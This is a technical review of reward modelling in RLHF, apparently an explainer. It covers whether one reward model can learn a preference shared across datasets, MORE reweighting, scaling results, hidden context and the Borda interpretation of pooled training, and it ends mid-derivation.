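# Can a single reward model capture a preference shared across different populations and datasets?

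## What a reward model learns and what "shared" could mean

A reward model is a function that gives a numerical score to each answer a language model might write to a prompt. Developers fit it to records of people choosing the better of two answers to the same prompt, which raises the scores of answers like those people picked. They then train the language model to write answers that score well. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) called it the primary strategy for preparing language models for release. Developers often combine choices from several datasets, which different people produced for different purposes, as if all those people had judged by one standard. Researchers disagree about whether such a standard exists and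 whether one function could learn it.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) divides the procedure into three stages that follow the model's initial training to predict text from a very large collection. Developers first train the model to imitate good answers written by people. They then collect comparisons between answers and fit the reward model to them. Finally, they train the model against the reward model's scores. The second stage uses comparisons because comparing two answers is much easier than writing an ideal one, and because there is seldom a single correct answer when judging qualities such as tone or harmlessness.

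Liu and colleagues take an example from *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024). Someone asked whether the model knew who the South African president was. One model replied "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political positions change, and suggested checking a recent source. The person preferred the second answer. It was more up to date, but also longer and more cautious, and we can't tell from the comparison alone which of these differences explains the preference.

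### From choices to scores

Getting from choices to scores takes an assumption about how the two are related. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model. Write $r(x,y)$ for the reward of answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The chance that a person prefers answer $A$ to answer $B$ is then

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give 50%, and the probability approaches 100% as $A$'s reward rises further above $B$'s. If 70% of choices go to $A$, the matching reward difference is $\ln(0.7/0.3)$, or about 0.85.

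Developers find the rewards by minimising the logistic loss. With $y^+$ for the answer a person chose and $y^-$ for the one they passed over, this is

$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\sum_{(x,\,y^+,\,y^-)} \log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big).$$

On the 70/30 split, the average loss per comparison is 0.69 at a reward difference of zero, falls to its minimum of 0.61 at a difference of 0.85, and rises to 0.95 at a difference of 3. Beyond 0.85, the predictions for $A$ are too confident, and increasing the difference raises the loss from the 30% of choices that went to $B$ by more than it lowers the loss from the other 70%.

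In practice, a reward model is a language model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. Liu and colleagues write the simplest version as a weighted sum, $r(x,y) = \eta^\top \phi(x,y)$. The language model represents a prompt $x$ and answer $y$ as a list of numbers, or features, $\phi(x,y)$ (4,096 of them in LLaMA 7B), and $\eta$ holds one weight for each. Because the weights apply to any text, the reward model can score answers that nobody has judged.

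The formula uses only differences between rewards, so adding 5 to the reward of every answer to a prompt leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged. The amount added can even vary from prompt to prompt. *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* (2023) therefore counts two reward functions as equivalent when they differ by a function of the prompt alone, $r(x,y) - r'(x,y) = f(x)$. It takes the definition from *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which shows that equivalent rewards imply the same choices and the same best policy (the policy is the language model under training, seen as a rule that gives each possible answer a probability). A score of 4 therefore has no meaning on its own and cannot be compared with a 4 on another prompt or from another reward model. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) fixed the zero by convention, shifting its scores so that the human-written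 summaries in its data averaged 0. Doubling every reward, by contrast, would change the predicted 70% to 84%.

### From scores to a trained model

In the last stage developers look for the policy $\pi$ that earns the most reward without moving too far from the model they started with, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\, r(x,y) \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big].$$

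The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence term measures how far the new probabilities have moved from the old ones, and $\beta$ sets how strongly to penalize that movement. According to Stiennon and colleagues, the penalty deters the policy from collapsing onto one kind of answer and keeps its answers similar to those the reward model was trained on, where its scores are most reliable.

The objective has an exact solution, though training may not reach it. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) use this solution to trace how a reward difference affects the model's behaviour. The best policy multiplies the starting probability of each answer by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ and rescales the results to sum to one. Suppose the starting model writes $A$ and $B$ equally often, and 70% of annotators, the people who make the choices, prefer $A$. At $\beta = 1$, the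 trained model writes $A$ seven times for every three times it writes $B$. At $\beta = 0.1$, it writes $A$ about 4,800 times for each $B$, so a moderate majority among annotators becomes near-certainty in the model. Halpern and colleagues warn that small errors in combining people's judgments can grow in the same way.

*Direct Preference Optimization* skips the separate reward model and trains the policy directly on the comparisons, with a reward implicit in the policy's own probabilities. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) trained a model to answer questions with the help of a web browser, and got its best results by sampling 64 answers and keeping the one with the highest reward model score. Choosing this way uses only the order of the scores.

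### Calibration error

The accuracy of a reward model is the share of test comparisons in which it scores the preferred answer higher. Doubling every reward doesn't change accuracy, but it would considerably change the policy trained on those rewards. Researchers therefore also check calibration, meaning whether the probabilities implied by the rewards match how often people choose each answer.

The standard measure is the expected calibration error, which *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) adopted as its main metric. For each test comparison, take the probability that the reward model gives to the answer it favours; this is its confidence. Divide the range from 0 to 1 into $M$ equal bins and sort the $N$ comparisons into them by confidence. In each bin $B_m$, compare the average confidence with the accuracy, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of comparisons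 it holds:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\Big|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\Big|.$$

If confidence in a bin averages 84% but people choose the model's favoured answer 70% of the time, the gap is 0.14. A bin with that gap and a quarter of the comparisons adds 0.035 to the total. *On Diversified Preferences of Large Language Model Alignment* (Zeng, Dai and colleagues, 2023) uses ten bins.

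A reward model's calibration is always relative to the choices of particular people. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) found that reward models trained only on comparisons of helpfulness were very well calibrated, while those trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness were slightly under-confident. They take good calibration as a reason to trust the scores during training, but only if the people who use the model resemble the crowdworkers who judged it.

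### Pooling, and the assumption behind it

Pooled training fits one reward model to several datasets mixed together. The logistic loss above sums over comparisons and does not depend on who made each one. Halpern and colleagues point out that this treats annotators as interchangeable and assumes that when two of them conflict, both are giving noisy readings of one underlying truth. Casper and colleagues find the same assumption in the usual formal description of feedback, where a single human has a single reward function and gives answers that vary by random error.

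The 70% from earlier could come from a hundred people who would each pick $A$ seven times in ten, or from seventy people who always pick $A$ and thirty who always pick $B$. The loss and the fitted difference of 0.85 are the same in both cases, but the variation is noise only in the first.

Agreement rates do not show which case is more common. Casper and colleagues cite rates of 63% to 77% from three projects, some between annotators and some between annotators and researchers. Much of the disagreement could reflect real differences of opinion, but a good deal can also arise among people whose values don't differ much. The researchers in Stiennon and colleagues' project had set the standard for a good summary themselves, yet they agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

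Seven datasets recur in the argument. Zeng and colleagues pooled the first five.

- Helpful: about 118,000 comparisons by crowdworkers, mostly in the United States, whom Bai and colleagues asked to pick the more helpful and honest of two replies, largely by their own sense of the words.
- Harmless: about 44,000 comparisons from the same project, in which workers tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the *more harmful* reply, so that the other one counts as better.
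- Summarize: 64,832 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts, by labellers whom Stiennon and colleagues trained to agree with the researchers.
- WebGPT: about 21,500 comparisons of answers with references, nearly all to questions from a Reddit forum for simple explanations. Nakano and colleagues gave their contractors a ranked list of criteria, with unsupported claims at the top.
- OASST1: conversations in 35 languages, which more than 13,500 volunteers wrote and ranked. Köpf, Kilcher and colleagues (2023), in *OpenAssistant Conversations*, merged conflicting rankings by a variant of Tideman's method, a voting rule, so the published ranks are already a collective verdict.
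- PRISM: ratings of 21 language models by 1,500 people from 75 countries, with a profile of each person.
- Community Alignment: a dataset which *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) introduced so that developers could train models on a wider range of preferences.

A dataset can contain many comparisons but get a large share of them from a few people. At one stage, roughly 20 crowdworkers had supplied about 80% of Bai and colleagues' data. Five of WebGPT's 56 contractors provided about half of its data, and Köpf and colleagues report that a small number of very active users contributed much of OASST1. A reward model fitted to one of these datasets may learn the habits of a few dozen people more than the preferences of a population.

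### Four meanings of "shared"

Suppose two equal-sized groups of annotators compare a detailed answer $A$ with a brief answer $B$, and 88% of the first group choose $A$ but only 27% of the second do. Under the Bradley–Terry model, these shares correspond to reward differences of $+2$ and $-1$. Across both groups, 57% choose $A$, which gives a fitted difference of 0.30. A "shared" reward could mean any of four things.

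"Shared" could mean that everybody holds the same reward, up to noise. Then the true difference in reward is the same in both halves, and the gap between 88% and 27% is sampling error, which is possible with ten annotators but not with ten thousand. A dataset that doesn't record who made each choice would hide this problem because it contains only the 57%.

"Shared" could mean a common component to which each group adds its own deviation. Zeng and colleagues write this for datasets as $r = r^* + \tilde r$, where $r^*$ is the shared reward and $\tilde r$ is what they call "reward drift". In the example, the shared part might be $+0.5$, with deviations of $+1.5$ and $-1.5$, though other splits add up to the same totals.

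A weaker claim is that people care about the same features but weigh them differently. In Liu and colleagues' weighted sum, all groups would share the features $\phi$, but each would have its own weights $\eta$. Say answer $A$ is one unit better on detail and answer $B$ is one unit better on brevity. A group that gives detail a weight of 3 and brevity a weight of 1 prefers $A$ by 2 units, while a group with weights of 1 and 2 prefers $B$ by 1 unit.

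Finally, "shared" can describe a compromise, such as the 0.30, which neither half holds. It is perfectly calibrated for the pool, because it predicts the 57% that the pool chooses, but it misses each half by about 31 percentage points. A low calibration error on mixed data therefore doesn't prove that the reward model has found something people have in common.

Researchers in this debate mean different things by "shared", which explains some of their apparent conflict. Casper and colleagues write that a single reward function cannot represent a diverse society. They reject the idea of one reward held by all, but their objection leaves open a common component or common features. Halpern and colleagues describe a compromise, since on their analysis pooled training acts much like a vote when annotators disagree. Zeng and colleagues claim a common component, but they define it in two ways, ideally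 as "the general values among people" and in practice as whatever preference information the datasets share. These could differ, since five datasets might agree either because people everywhere want the same thing or because five teams of developers gave similar instructions to similar workers.

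## The case for one shared reward with deviations in each dataset

Zeng and colleagues make the fullest case that one reward model can learn what several datasets have in common. The average reading of several thermometers is usually closer to the true temperature than a single reading, because their biases partly cancel. Similarly, if each preference dataset records a common preference plus its own deviations, training on many datasets could reinforce the common preference while the deviations partly cancel.

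*On Diverse Preferences for Large Language Model Alignment* (2023) tested the argument on one small model, Pythia-1.4B, which has 1.4 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The final version of the paper, published at the EMNLP conference in 2024, used four models of up to 13 billion parameters. The two versions use nearly the same method but report benefits of different sizes.

The 2023 version also has the best evidence that the five datasets overlap. Zeng and colleagues trained a separate reward model on each dataset and tested each model on all five. The table gives the percentage of test comparisons each model got right, compared with 50% for guessing.

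| Trained on | Helpful | Harmless | OASST1 | WebGPT | Summarize |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 66.8 | 35.9 | 62.9 | 60.1 | 53.3 |
| Harmless | 35.7 | 67.2 | 43.1 | 38.4 | 47.2 |
| OASST1 | 59.1 | 43.3 | 66.6 | 66.3 | 55.8 |
| WebGPT | 61.0 | 41.1 | 64.0 | 67.4 | 49.1 |
| Summarize | 60.1 | 42.6 | 58.7 | 60.4 | 58.4 |

The model trained on WebGPT, without any OASST1 conversations, picked the preferred OASST1 reply 64% of the time, compared with 66.6% for the model trained on OASST1. Excluding Harmless, eleven of the twelve transfers from one dataset to another were more accurate than chance. But on every dataset, the model trained on that dataset was the most accurate, so each dataset also has something specific to it.

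Harmless is the exception. A reward model trained on Helpful picks the preferred Harmless reply only 36% of the time, which is worse than chance. Bai and colleagues had also found that training on one of these datasets gave worse-than-chance accuracy on the other.

### The decomposition

As before, the reward function learned from dataset $i$ is a shared part plus a deviation, $r_i = r^* + \tilde r_i$. Zeng and colleagues treat a reward model trained on $K$ datasets mixed together as a weighted average of $K$ separate reward models:

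$$r(x,y) = \sum_{i=1}^{K}\lambda_i\, r_i(x,y) = r^*(x,y) + \sum_{i=1}^{K}\lambda_i\, \tilde r_i(x,y), \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{K}\lambda_i = 1.$$

Because the weights $\lambda_i$ add up to one, the weighted average always includes the full shared reward. The weights change only how much the deviations contribute. In the earlier example of a detailed and a brief answer, the deviations of $+1.5$ and $-1.5$ cancel when the weights are equal. With weights of 80% and 20%, they add $0.8 \times 1.5 - 0.2 \times 1.5 = 0.9$ to the shared reward of 0.5.

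Developers who simply mix datasets choose such weights unintentionally, because each dataset counts in proportion to its size, $\lambda_i = |\mathcal{D}_i|/|\mathcal{D}|$. Zeng and colleagues list 92,858 training comparisons for Summarize and 17,106 for WebGPT, out of about 214,000 across all five datasets. Plain mixing would give Summarize 43% of the weight and WebGPT 8%, only because one team collected more data.

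They also argue that ordinary training inflates the deviations. Substituting the decomposition into the logistic loss gives a reward difference of $\Delta r^* + \Delta \tilde r$ between the chosen and rejected answers. Raising either term lowers the loss, and the gradient multiplies both by the same factor, so training enlarges a dataset's deviations along with the shared reward.

The loss indeed does not separate the two terms, but that doesn't mean deviations always grow. Where two datasets conflict over similar answers, enlarging one dataset's deviation raises the loss on the other's comparisons, so training settles at a finite compromise. Deviations can grow more on kinds of prompts that only one dataset contains.

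### How MORE sets the weights

Zeng and colleagues' training method, MORE, uses gradients to recompute the weights at each training step. The gradient of a loss measures how fast the loss would rise as each parameter increases, and training moves the parameters in the opposite direction.

1. Draw a mixed batch with the same number of comparisons from every dataset. The final version takes 16 from each of the five.
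2. For each dataset, compute the gradient $g_i$ of its loss with respect to the reward head, the model's last layer.
3. Find the weights that make the combined gradient as short as possible:
$$\lambda = \arg\min_{\lambda}\Big\|\sum_{i=1}^{K}\lambda_i g_i\Big\|^2, \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{K}\lambda_i = 1,\quad \lambda_i \ge 0.$$
4. Multiply each dataset's loss by its weight, add the results, and update the whole model on the sum.

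The third step takes little compute because it uses only the reward head, which has a few thousand parameters, while the full model has billions. The 2023 version also averages each gradient with those from earlier steps, which Zeng and colleagues found necessary.

Suppose a reward head has two parameters and is trained on two datasets, A and B, whose gradients are $(4,1)$ and $(-2,1)$. The gradients have opposite signs for the first parameter and are equal for the second. If A gets weight $\lambda$ and B gets $1-\lambda$, the combined gradient is $(6\lambda - 2,\; 1)$. It is shortest at $\lambda = 1/3$, where the conflicting components cancel and leave only the shared component, $(0,1)$.

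A Frank–Wolfe solver finds these weights by starting from equal weights, which give a combined gradient of $(1,1)$. It takes the dot product of each dataset's gradient with this combined gradient, which is 5 for A and $-1$ for B. It then moves weight to the dataset with the lowest product, B, until doing so no longer shortens the combined gradient. Here, one move reaches the weights $1/3$ for A and $2/3$ for B. With more datasets, the solver repeats the procedure.

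Suppose instead that 80% of the comparisons come from A and the developers mix the data without reweighting it. The combined gradient is then $(2.8, 1)$. Its dot product with B's gradient is $-4.6$, so a small step against it lowers the loss on A but raises the loss on B. A small step against the shortest combination, $(0,1)$, lowers both losses at the same rate. In general, if the shortest combination is nonzero, a small enough step against it lowers the loss on every dataset. But this guarantee covers only the reward head, because MORE sets the weights using only that layer's gradients.

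So the two-gradient example makes MORE look like a filter that removes deviations and keeps the shared reward. The appendix to the final version supports a weaker reading, because its formula shortens the whole combined gradient, including any shared part. This amounts to shortening the deviations only if the shared part is the same in every dataset and at right angles to the deviations. The example meets both conditions, since A's gradient is $(0,1)+(4,0)$ and B's is $(0,1)+(-2,0)$. Real datasets with prompts as different as those of Summarize and Harmless may not meet them.

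If B's gradient is $(1,1)$ instead, both gradients have the same sign in each parameter, and the combined gradient is $(3\lambda+1,\;1)$. This is shortest at $\lambda=0$, so MORE puts all the weight on B for that step. The method favours datasets with short gradients. A gradient can be short because the model already fits the dataset well. It can also be short because the annotators contradicted one another so often that the gradients from their comparisons cancel, in which case MORE gives extra weight to the noisiest data.

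### What the experiments found

In the 2023 version, Zeng and colleagues trained on 17,106 comparisons from each dataset. Plain mixing averaged 60.1% accuracy over the five test sets, and MORE averaged 62.4%. About four fifths of the gain came from Harmless, where accuracy rose from 52.6% to 61.9%. Calibration error fell only from 0.078 to 0.074. Training on the datasets one after another did as well as MORE when Harmless came last (62.5%), but accuracy was between 60.3% and 61.9% when Harmless came earlier.

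The final version used 40,000 comparisons from each dataset. The next table gives average accuracy over the five test sets, followed by calibration error. "Specialists" are separate reward models, each tested only on the dataset it learned from. "Averaged" adds the scores of the separate models with equal weights.

| Base model | Specialists | Averaged | Plain mixing | MORE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
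| Pythia-1.4B | 65.5% / 0.036 | 54.9% / 0.054 | 62.6% / 0.054 | 63.3% / 0.036 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 65.4% / 0.034 | 54.8% / 0.069 | 64.0% / 0.046 | 64.0% / 0.037 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 69.4% / 0.033 | 58.2% / 0.039 | 70.1% / 0.057 | 70.3% / 0.046 |
| LLaMA2-13B | 70.9% / 0.028 | 53.4% / 0.047 | 70.9% / 0.056 | 70.3% / 0.050 |

(These accuracies are means of the five results for each model. The averages that Zeng and colleagues print differ from them in a few places, by up to 0.7 points.)

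MORE no longer has a clear advantage in accuracy. Sampling error is around half a point with test sets of this size, and plain mixing is slightly ahead at 13B. MORE's large gain on Harmless has also disappeared, with both methods scoring 64.57% at 1.4B. Between the versions, Zeng and colleagues more than doubled the data and cut the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, by a factor of fifty. Plain mixing most likely did badly on Harmless in 2023 because of the training settings, but the versions differ in too many ways to be sure.

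The remaining benefit is better calibration. MORE reduces calibration error by about a third at 1.4B parameters, a fifth at 7B and a tenth at 13B, so the improvement shrinks as the models grow.

Zeng and colleagues emphasize Helpful and Harmless most. On those two test sets, with LLaMA2-7B, accuracy averages 72.40% with plain mixing and 72.32% with MORE, but MORE cuts calibration error by about half, from 0.0284 to 0.0143. The two specialists do about as well, averaging 0.0153. MORE also gives less extreme scores. On Helpful, the unusually large positive reward differences average 0.81 with MORE and 1.05 with plain mixing. The comparison on five datasets doesn't include the natural baseline of simply rescaling all the rewards, which leaves accuracy unchanged.

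They then used the rewards to tune a language model and asked GPT-4 to compare the answers. GPT-4 judged each pair twice, with the order swapped the second time, and inconsistent verdicts counted as ties. MORE won 45% of the comparisons, tied 23% and lost 32%. This is the best evidence that better calibration matters in practice, though it comes from one AI judge. Perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is under a model (lower is better), was worse for MORE on harmlessness.

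The poor results of averaging are a problem for the theory behind MORE, whose decomposition treats a reward model trained on mixed data as a weighted average of separate ones. If that were accurate, averaging with equal weights should do about as well as mixing equal amounts of data, but it does 12 points worse at 7B and over 17 points worse at 13B. Averaging and pooling also give different results under the Bradley–Terry model. The two groups with reward differences of $+2$ and $-1$ have a mean of 0.5, but pooled training on their choices gives 0.30. In the 2023 version, averaging was less than a point behind plain mixing, so its failure must depend partly on how developers train and scale the separate models. Still, the decomposition is better read as an analogy for pooled training than as a description of it.

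Averaging also shows why calibration error should be reported alongside accuracy. At 7B and 13B, the averaged scores are better calibrated than MORE's, but at 13B they pick the preferred answer only 53% of the time. A reward model that gives every comparison a probability near 50% and is right about half the time is well calibrated, but it is nearly useless for telling which answer people prefer.

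The experiments don't test the weights on unbalanced data, the problem that motivated them. Zeng and colleagues resampled the data so that every dataset contributed equally, so Summarize never had its 43% share under plain mixing. They promised a test on unbalanced data in the 2023 version, but in the final version they balanced the datasets again and reported that balancing made no significant difference in preliminary experiments.

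### Many shared rewards fit the same data

There is a more basic difficulty with the decomposition. In the same example, where the reward differences are $+2$ and $-1$, a shared part of $+2$ with deviations of 0 and $-3$ fits just as well as a shared part of $+0.5$. So does a shared part of $-1$ with deviations of $+3$ and 0. In general, any function $h(x,y)$ can move from the deviations to the shared reward:

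$$r_i = (r^* + h) + (\tilde r_i - h).$$

Every $r_i$ stays the same, so the predictions and the loss do too. A single reward function also has an arbitrary zero, but that zero can vary only with the prompt. Because $h$ can also vary with the answer, it can reverse the shared ranking. For example, the common preference is for the detailed answer if the shared value is $+2$, but for the brief one if it is $-1$.

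None of Zeng and colleagues' equations imposes a condition that would single out one $r^*$. The obvious condition is that the deviations average to zero for every prompt and answer. With dataset weights $w_i$ that add up to one, this gives

$$\sum_i w_i \tilde r_i = 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad r^* = \sum_i w_i r_i.$$

The shared reward is then just the weighted mean of whichever datasets the developers used. Adding a third dataset that also has a difference of $+2$ raises the equally weighted mean from 0.5 to 1, although nobody's preferences have changed. In Zeng and colleagues' collection, four datasets mostly resemble one another and the fifth, Harmless, differs from them, so an equally weighted mean gives the four similar ones 80% of the weight.

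A different condition, minimizing the total size of the deviations, makes the shared reward the median, which is $+2$ for the three datasets. Zeng and colleagues also define an "agreed" comparison as one where all the separately trained models prefer the same answer. If only agreed comparisons count as shared, the three datasets share no preference on this pair. Each condition is defensible, and the comparisons alone don't determine which to use, because the choice depends on what "shared" should mean.

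Developers can avoid the choice by stating what the reward model is for. In *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026) learn a weight for every training comparison, using a small trusted dataset as a target. They calculate how giving each comparison slightly more weight during training would change the loss on the target, adjust the weights accordingly, and repeat. Most of their experiments use a reward model with half a billion parameters and comparisons from Arena, a website where users choose between two chatbots' answers.

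In one experiment, the target was a set of mathematics, science and coding comparisons labelled by experts or automatic checks. Training on 155,577 Arena comparisons with equal weights gave a test loss of 0.6631, only slightly better than the 0.693 from guessing. Learning weights that took account of the target reduced the loss to 0.5572. In another experiment, Driss and colleagues combined 45,000 human-labelled comparisons with 110,000 labelled by Google's Gemini 3 Flash. With equal weights, the mixture did no better than the human labels alone, but with weights learned for the target, it did better than either source alone.

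The best weights also depended on the aim. When Driss and colleagues wanted the reward model to rank chatbots as Arena's users do, equal weights gave a rank correlation of 0.541, weights learned to reduce the loss on target comparisons gave 0.565, and weights learned for the ranking itself gave 0.625. They also found that choosing weights by their effect over only one or a few training steps did much worse than choosing them by their effect over longer stretches. This result doesn't apply directly to MORE, which has no target, but MORE also sets its weights from the current step and doesn't measure their effect on the finished model.

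### Larger models and more data

Zeng and colleagues tested every reward model on new comparisons from the five datasets used for training. A model could achieve high accuracy on these by learning separate patterns for each dataset and identifying which dataset a comparison came from. A preference that people share should also predict choices in a sixth dataset that the model has never seen.

The best reply is that the experiments were small, and that larger models trained on more data learn something general. The results above partly support this. Compared with the specialists, plain mixing lowers accuracy by 2.9 points at 1.4B and 1.4 points at 2.8B, but doesn't lower it on average at 7B or 13B. Accuracy on WebGPT, the smallest dataset, rises by nearly five points with mixing at both 7B and 13B. Bai and colleagues likewise found that larger models handle a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness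 data better, although accuracy rose somewhat more regularly with size when the models were trained on only one kind.

Size may not be the whole cause of the improvement between 2.8B and 7B, because the base model also changes from Pythia to the newer LLaMA2. A large model can also fit conflicting datasets without learning a preference they share. Harmless prompts look unlike Summarize prompts, so the model can learn a separate standard for each.

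In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) ran the larger experiment. They took questions from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer websites, and counted the answer with more net votes as preferred. They trained models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on the resulting set of about 15 million comparisons. All the main tests came from other sources.

Reward models sometimes transfer surprisingly well between datasets. In a preliminary comparison using 800,000 pairs and a 7B model, training on StackExchange gave 62.8% accuracy in predicting the choices of Arena users, and training only on its mathematics board gave 62.9%. ArmoRM, an existing general-purpose reward model, scored 60.2%. The qualities that make people vote for an answer about mathematics evidently overlap with those that make them prefer a chatbot's reply. The source still mattered, since training on Reddit votes gave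 only 55.1%.

With the full data, the results depended on the kind of test.

- Tests with planted flaws, such as factual errors or fluent answers that miss the question: the loss fell steadily with more data, at every model size.
- Tests with a correct answer, in mathematics, coding and general knowledge: the 72B model improved on all of them and the 7B model on some. The 1.5B model improved on none.
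- Tests of subjective preference, with labels from Arena users, trained annotators or GPT-4: more data brought no lasting improvement, and sometimes the loss rose.

This is good evidence for a fairly narrow shared component. Scale improves the ability to recognize correct and relevant answers, which people with different tastes can all want, but millions more votes did not help on questions of taste.

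Wang and colleagues suspect that style is partly to blame. Early in training, their model was right 82% of the time when voters had preferred the longer answer and 57% when they had preferred the shorter one. The first figure then stayed about level, while the second climbed slowly for the rest of training. So the model learned the majority's preference for longer answers almost at once and needed far more data to learn the exceptions. As it came to rely less on length, it also agreed less with judges who like long answers. Once the researchers adjusted for length and formatting, the 72B model did beat the 7B model on two of the three subjective tests, but more training data still brought no improvement.

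The judges' preferences also affect when it is best to stop training. Wang and colleagues used the 72B model to pick the best of 256 answers to each prompt and had AI judges rate the picks on two standard benchmarks. On Arena Hard, whose judge is told to value concise answers, results improved up to about 10 million training comparisons. On Alpaca Eval, which favours long answers, they peaked at 0.6 million.

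*WorldPM* also suggests a more practical version of the decomposition, in which a model learns the general part first and is then adapted to a particular dataset. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned their 72B preference model on HelpSteer2, which has about 7,000 comparisons by trained annotators. Starting from this model instead of an ordinary language model raised accuracy on a coding test from 60.8% to 69.3%, and accuracy on Arena users' choices from 64.8% to 66.7%. With 800,000 comparisons to fine-tune on, the gains shrank to 1.3 and 0.8 points. A general preference model is therefore most useful to developers who have little data of their own, and it helps more with correctness than with taste.

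Scaling up reward models may not keep improving them, at least in the usual design, which outputs a single number. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) found that at 7 to 8 billion parameters, these models outperformed generative reward models, which write out a judgment in words. But they improved only marginally when scaled up to 70 billion, while the generative models improved substantially between 7 and 32 billion.

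A reward model may fail on a new dataset because nothing in its training bears on the choices there, even if the underlying preferences are the same. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) trained four simple reward models, each on 10,000 comparisons from a different dataset, and tested them all on one common set. Accuracy depended partly on how well the training comparisons connected with the kinds of answers in the test. Another reward model supplied all the test labels, so the experiment doesn't measure differences between groups of people.

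A single reward function can also accommodate different preferences if the prompt states them. The score $r(x,y)$ depends on the prompt $x$, so the function can favour different answers to "explain this to a child" and "explain this to a lawyer" without conflict. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tests how well current reward models do this. For each of 1,097 tasks, language models wrote four answers in different styles, then four prompts, each suited to one answer. For example, one prompt about armed robbery asks for a precise legal definition, while another asks for an explanation to use in a safety workshop for teenagers.

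The best of 24 reward models picked the matching answer in 69.97% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. The best score for ranking the matching answer above all three others was 49.27%, against 25% for guessing. Current reward models therefore respond to a stated preference, but often too weakly to outweigh the qualities they reward in general. Language models wrote both the prompts and the answers, and people inspected only a fifth of the tasks, so the scores measure how well reward models follow requests about style. Annotators in the five original datasets mostly didn't state their preferences, so a reward model can infer those preferences only from the annotators' choices.

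## The view that a single reward is a vote among annotators

A reward model receives a prompt and an answer, but no information about who is choosing or what standard they are applying. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses "hidden context" for anything that affects people's choices but isn't an input to the reward model. If hidden context leads people to choose differently, a function that gives each answer one score has to combine their conflicting preferences. On this view, fitting one reward to people who disagree applies a voting rule, usually one that the developers never consciously chose, rather than discovering a preference they share.

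An and Du (2026) argue in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that, in machine learning in general, when training combines the preferences of people who disagree, the loss function acts as a rule for combining them. Social choice theory is the mathematical study of such rules.

### Hidden context

Siththaranjan and colleagues write the value of an answer as $u(y,z)$, where $y$ is the answer and $z$ is everything the reward model doesn't receive. The win probability of $a$ over $b$ is the share of cases in which $a$ is worth more:

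$$p(a,b) = \Pr_z\big[u(a,z) > u(b,z)\big],$$

with ties counting half. The annotator's identity is part of $z$. So are the instructions the annotator was following, facts that the annotator knew and the model didn't, and momentary lapses of judgment. Pooled data merge all of these into one table of win probabilities.

In one of their examples, a company trains a chatbot to advise high school students on college admissions. Most of its customers have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Most comparisons therefore go against answers that mention it, and the chatbot learns to mention it less. Most students gain slightly, while the low-income students lose advice they depend on. (The comparisons show which answer each student prefers, but not how much is at stake.)

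Siththaranjan and colleagues also ran an experiment on Helpful and Harmless, the two datasets on which reward models transfer worse than chance. When a developer pools them, the instruction each annotator followed becomes hidden context. The researchers trained reward models on each dataset separately and on both together, then tested them on jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. For each prompt, each reward model scored one safe answer and one harmful one.

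| Reward model | Prefers the harmful answer | Accuracy on Helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmless only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, distributional | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Both, distributional and cautious | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The last two rows use the proposed remedy, a reward model that gives each answer a distribution of scores instead of a single score. The distribution is wide where hidden context makes a large difference. The cautious version scores an answer by the bottom 1% of its distribution, which penalizes answers that look good by one standard and terrible by another. This halved the rate of harmful choices compared with the ordinary pooled model and lowered accuracy on Helpful by two points.

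In another version of the method, the answers explained 89% of the variation in scores on Helpful and 77% on Harmless, but only 53% on the two datasets combined. This drop showed that something was missing, even though the model had no labels identifying which dataset each comparison came from.

The ordinary pooled model falls between the two specialists, which isn't surprising because almost any way of combining the datasets would produce that result. The experiment is good evidence that hidden context matters, but it doesn't identify the voting rule, which a theorem establishes instead.

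### The Borda theorem

Take one prompt with $m$ candidate answers. Suppose that annotators compare every pair equally often, that the data are unlimited, and that each answer can have any reward at all. The Bradley–Terry loss is then

$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\sum_{a \neq b} p(a,b)\,\log \sigma\big(r(a)-r(b)\big).$$

At the minimum, the derivative with respect to each $r(a)$ is zero, which gives

$$\sum_{b \neq a} \sigma\big(r(a)-r(b)\big) = \sum_{b \neq a} p(a,b).$$

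The right-hand side is $(m-1)\,B(a)$, where $B(a)$ is the Borda score of $a$, its average win probability against the other answers. The left-hand side is the same total as predicted by the fitted rewards. So the fitted rewards reproduce every answer's average win probability, even if their predictions for individual pairs are wrong.

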